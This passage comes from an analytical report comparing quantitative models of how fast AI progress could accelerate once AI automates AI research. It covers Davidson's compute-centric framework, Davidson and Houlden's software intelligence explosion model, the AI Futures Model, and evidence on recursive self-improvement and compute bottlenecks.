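His estimate of 10,000 is a compromise between conflicting pieces of evidence. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guesses that crossing the gap might take two more increases of that size, or a factor of 90,000. Brain sizes and IQ scores suggest a factor of only about 100. If the hardest tasks require training on projects that last for months, the factor could exceed 100,000. He considers anything from 10 to 100,000,000 plausible.

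The speed depends on three inputs:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the quality of the training algorithms. Davidson first supposes that nobody uses AI to help with research. In that case, effective compute grows about fivefold a year as long as developers can keep increasing the share of the world's AI chips used for a single training run. Once they can't, growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year. Growth averages about threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years.

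Davidson then adds the feedback from automation to research. If AI does a fraction x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x), so automating half of the tasks at least doubles output. AI can also do far more of its tasks than people did, though the tasks that still need people limit how much this helps. With Davidson's best guess for that bottleneck, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)³, which is eightfold when x is one half.

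*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates that at the start of takeoff, when AI can do 20% of tasks across the economy, it would do 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research and speed up that research 1.3 to 1.8 times. This feedback grows stronger as better AI takes over more tasks.

| Version of the model | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no AI help with research | 8 years |
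| Full model, no AI help with research | 12 years |
| Full model with AI help | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with varied inputs | 3 years |

Without AI help, takeoff is slower in the full model than in the simple calculation because the full model includes more bottlenecks. AI help then cuts the time by more than half. The median of the varied runs is shorter still, partly because the gap can't be larger than the distance between today's AI and AGI, so it can't be large if AGI is easy to train. In the middle 80% of runs, takeoff lasts from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

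The difficulty of training AGI has a large effect on takeoff speed. Davidson's median estimate is that training would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms, and he gives a 25% chance of a takeoff in less than a year. If his median were 10³¹, he would raise that chance to 40%. Developers would then reach the gap while their largest training runs still used a small share of the world's chips, and they could cross much of it by using more chips. This is a hardware overhang, although it involves no new method.

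Davidson models research as a learning curve in which cumulative research spending replaces production in Wright's law. Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of software quality, which corresponds to an exponent b of 1.25, or a learning rate of 58%. For chips, each doubling of spending produces about five doublings of computation per dollar.

In Davidson's framework, AGI comes from improving and scaling up current methods. After running the simulation, he adjusted his final probabilities by eye to allow for some kinds of sudden progress, but the simulation itself does not include breakthroughs. Astral Codex Ten notes that he concedes this, and concludes that his model describes how the current approach will proceed and will not persuade anyone who expects a new one.

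### Forethought's software intelligence explosion

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start at a later point, when AI can fully automate AI research. They suppose that 30 AI copies replace each human researcher. Each copy is as capable as the researcher but thinks 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Computing power stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software, which in their model includes data and training techniques as well as algorithms.

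Leaving out some constants, their law of motion is

growth in S per year = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α), with L proportional to S

S is the level of software, and R is research input, which combines labour, L, with computation for experiments, C. The constant a sets the overall pace. A λ below 1 means researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. The higher β is, the faster improvements become harder to find. α is the importance of labour relative to computation. Labour grows with S because better software amounts to more or better AI researchers.

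These equations determine how long each doubling of software takes compared with the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p·(1/r − 1))

Here p is λα and r is λα/β, where r is the returns to software research. r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles, so it resembles the exponent in Wright's law. If r is 1, each doubling of software requires twice as much research as the last, but there are also twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and progress speeds up, while if r is below 1, progress slows down.

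Small changes in the time per doubling add up. Suppose software doubles ten times, a 1,024-fold improvement, and the first doubling takes a year.

| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less | 7 weeks | 4.5 years |
| The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 20% more | 5.2 years | 26 years |

Even in the fastest case, the first three doublings take more than half of the total time.

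Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.3 for p and 1.2 for r, which at first make each doubling only about 3% shorter than the one before. With p at 0.3, even an infinite r would shorten each doubling by just 19%. The 20% case requires values well above their medians, such as a p of 0.6 and an r of 2.2. The slow case requires only their median p and an r of about 0.5.

Software also has a ceiling in this model. Davidson and Houlden lower r by a fixed amount with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and after that each doubling takes longer than the last. Davidson and Houlden warn that this pattern of decline could be badly wrong in either direction.

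### Where the values come from

The first of the three main parameters is the initial speed-up, or how much faster software improves once AI has automated research. In a survey, five AI researchers gave answers that implied a tenfold speed-up when they were asked directly, and a 28-fold speed-up when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. The model's equations give 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

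The second parameter is r. They began with Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjusted it five times.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision record | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pre-training | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers stop getting larger hardware to work with | 1.7 |
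| Improvements get harder before full automation | 1.2 |

Only the first figure is a direct estimate of r. The adjustment for hardware uses the ratio of two measured rates, and the others rely heavily on judgement. Without the doubling in the second row, the same proportional adjustments would give a final value of 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 to reflect the uncertainty.

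The third parameter, the distance to the ceiling, is even more speculative. They suppose that AI able to automate research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years of learning. Matching human efficiency would then be a 10,000-fold improvement. They guess that AI could improve by another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ beyond that, because it could learn from much more and better material and wouldn't have the physical constraints of a brain. After allowing for uncertainty in the human comparison, they put the total possible improvement between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶. The largest historical gain in training efficiency they mention is about a hundredfold over three years.

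They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges and estimated about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years' worth. For the same amounts of progress within four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall rate, or about a tenfold increase in effective compute.

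In a variant where AI's help with research builds up over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%. Davidson and Houlden suspect this is because the variant also starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

### Where a breakthrough would enter

In this model, a breakthrough could raise S at once, which would be a jump. It could raise a, so that every doubling takes less time, or lower β, which would raise r. It could also raise the ceiling and so prolong the improvement period.

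Davidson and Houlden simulate none of these changes. They say they underestimate the chances of both extremes because they leave out new paradigms and the possibility that the current one stalls soon after AI automates research. They think 30 years of progress in one year would probably require a major paradigm shift.

Earlier breakthroughs do affect their results, though, through the starting pace. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months. To get this figure, they start with Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shorten the doubling time to six months to include improvements after pre-training, and then to three because a more capable AI is worth more than extra copies of the old one.

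Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the measured gain to the transformer and growing budgets. If these gains are running out, the average pace of the years measured is too high a baseline for the next period without a new method. Gains that depend on growing budgets would also stop when computing power is fixed. Davidson and Houlden lower r to allow for this, but keep the three-month starting point.

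Running their equations with different baselines shows roughly how much this matters. The first row uses their median values, and the other rows differ only in the values listed.

| Assumption | Doublings of software in the first year |
|---|---|
| Median values | 26 |
| Recent pace halved, to one doubling every six months | 17 |
| Recent pace and r both halved | 8 |
| New method arrives after 15 doublings | 34 |

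The 26 doublings amount to a little over three years of recent overall progress, which agrees with the published results. Halving the baseline makes everything take twice as long, so reaching 26 doublings takes two years, but it doesn't change whether progress speeds up or slows down.

Halving r does change that, and a burst of progress could affect both numbers. Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth of software by the growth of research input. If a recent breakthrough temporarily doubled the growth of software while research input grew as usual, the estimate of r would be twice as high as it should be. This may have inflated Davidson and Houlden's estimate, which comes from computer vision, where AlexNet had set off rapid improvement.

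In the last row, the new method brings no jump and only restores r to 1.2 and the distance to the ceiling to its original length. It arrives about five months into the simulation, when the old method's doublings have started to take longer, and begins another period of acceleration. These effects are invented, but the calculation shows that a breakthrough during takeoff could matter a lot even if its first version were no better than the existing AI.

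A baseline can also be too low. In 2023, Davidson assumed that the efficiency of algorithms for training AGI doubled every 2.5 years, deliberately slower than most measurements of software progress. The comparable doubling time in the 2025 model is six months, a rate five times as fast. Since 2024, Epoch's capabilities index has grown roughly twice as fast as before. A forecaster who treats this pace as normal will predict a faster takeoff, but it may be a temporary result of reasoning training.

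*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's 2023 report, objects to treating software and computation as separate factors, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. The reviewer calculates that between training runs of 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ operations, one such change could make the estimate about 150 times too low, and three would make it several million times too low.

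The reviewer also wouldn't have been shocked if a new trick for step-by-step reasoning had soon led to AGI, and argued that the model's efficiency measures couldn't capture such an advance. Developers did later find a powerful way to train models to reason, but most of the gain came after the initial jump. The reviewer was right that the model left out something important, but in this case a model of gradual improvement fit events better than a sudden leap to AGI would have.

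### How the AI Futures Project treats the same parts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, published the *AI Futures Model* in 2025. It divides AI research into coding and "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. In the model, AI first automates coding, then improves at choosing experiments, and finally reaches superintelligence. The group expects full automation of coding three to five years later than in its previous model, largely because it now expects less help from AI before that point.

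This model also uses effective compute, but the feedback works differently. Once AI has automated coding, computation for experiments becomes the main constraint, and better research taste gets more out of each experiment. Progress can speed up through taste alone if, with each doubling of effective compute, taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. This comparison serves much the same purpose as r. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose values that give the condition a 38% chance of holding.

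The median run with Lifland's values takes five years to go from automated coding to superintelligence. But his own median, which also accounts for factors outside the model, is two years, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's is 1.5. Their forecasts therefore depend at least as much on personal judgement about what the model omits as on the simulation.

The forecasters use METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will automate coding, and their estimate depends heavily on the current doubling time. Suppose automation requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, and today's horizon is 16 hours. The remaining seven doublings would take two years and four months at four months each, but three years and nine months at the average rate since 2019. The estimate also depends heavily on how much the doubling time shrinks as AI improves, so mistaking a burst for a lasting acceleration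 would cause a second error that also makes the predicted date too early.

### Evidence that AI speeds up its own improvement

AI researchers have greatly increased their use of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from near zero in February 2026 to around $600 by late August.

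These figures measure use and output of code, which can rise much faster than the quality of AI. If coding takes up half the time on a research project, making it eight times faster speeds up the project only 1.8 times. Reported speed-ups in AI progress are also far below eightfold. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress, while the METR assessment described by Globaia put the speed-up at about twofold.

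Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether this feedback is strong enough for progress to keep speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

returns to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The product of these terms plays the same role as r in Davidson and Houlden's model, except that researchers can in principle measure it before AI has automated all research.

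Using Epoch's capabilities index, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to sustain an acceleration. Reported gains among AI engineers suggest that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that it has been rising.

Even 9% may be too high for research as a whole. At that rate, a 14-point annual rise in the index would more than triple productivity each year. That is hard to reconcile with the pace of progress, which has at most about doubled. Engineers may be reporting faster coding while other work holds projects back. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose". They also say the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

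The feedback might also be strong for a while and then fade. Suppose training requires two procedures that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one. Reducing that procedure's computation by a factor of 100 cuts the total by just under half, and further improvements to it save almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. A growth spurt can also end because a procedure is near its limit. For example, code that already uses half of a processor's capacity can become only twice as efficient.

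*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots picking apples, because AI has so far contributed mainly the easier improvements. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 steps made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4% per step. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain and spent most of it on ideas that failed. Six AI models added little when METR gave them an already highly optimised version.

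This test started when few easy improvements were left. A method has many left just after its breakthrough, so AI agents that can't do much for a mature method might still be very useful for a new one. Even before agents are any good at finding breakthroughs, they could shorten the early part of a new method's improvement period, when past technologies often made quick gains. The takeoff models omit this possibility when their estimates of AI's usefulness come only from existing methods.

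### Whether scarce computation limits automated research

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and these tests use most of a company's research computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while computing power stays fixed, each researcher has less of it for testing ideas.

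How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. Suppose labour and computation are equally important, and AI raises labour 900-fold while computation stays the same.

| How well labour can replace computation | Increase in research input |
|---|---|
| Moderately, as Davidson and Houlden assume | 30-fold |
| Poorly, using Davidson's 2023 bottleneck value | 3.7-fold |
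| Not at all | None |

In the second case, even unlimited labour could raise research input only fourfold. One assumption can therefore determine whether automated research causes a dramatic or a modest acceleration.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Both later joined Cunningham's team, whose paper calls the findings inconclusive. Staff and computing power both grew quickly at leading companies in the last few of those years, so their effects are hard to separate. Steady growth makes it hard to separate experience from time in a learning curve in the same way.

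Davidson and Houlden offer some evidence that the bottleneck is mild. In interviews for *AI 2027*, AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of their computation would slow progress by only 40%. They could choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and waste less. But the cut was hypothetical, and a tenfold cut is much smaller than the 900-fold fall in computation per unit of labour that the model implies.

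A longer-term reply is that economic growth from AI could pay for more computation. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine automated research with an economic loop in which higher output funds further research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Infinite growth is impossible in reality, so the result is best read as meaning that growth in the model keeps speeding up until something outside the model limits it.

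*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disputes how easily growth can become infinite by a finite date. It argues that this happens only if the generation time, which is how long an improvement in AI takes to produce the next one, rapidly approaches zero. If every new AI requires at least a month of training, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time.

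Davidson and Houlden tested a milder version of this problem by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. Developers then have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making AI more capable. The requirement barely changed the results, because training time can keep shrinking. A practical minimum on training time would matter more, especially if developers also needed months to test each model. A new method that could train an AI in two weeks, as Byrnes expects, would shorten the generation time at once, so it could speed up takeoff even if its first version performed no better than existing AI.
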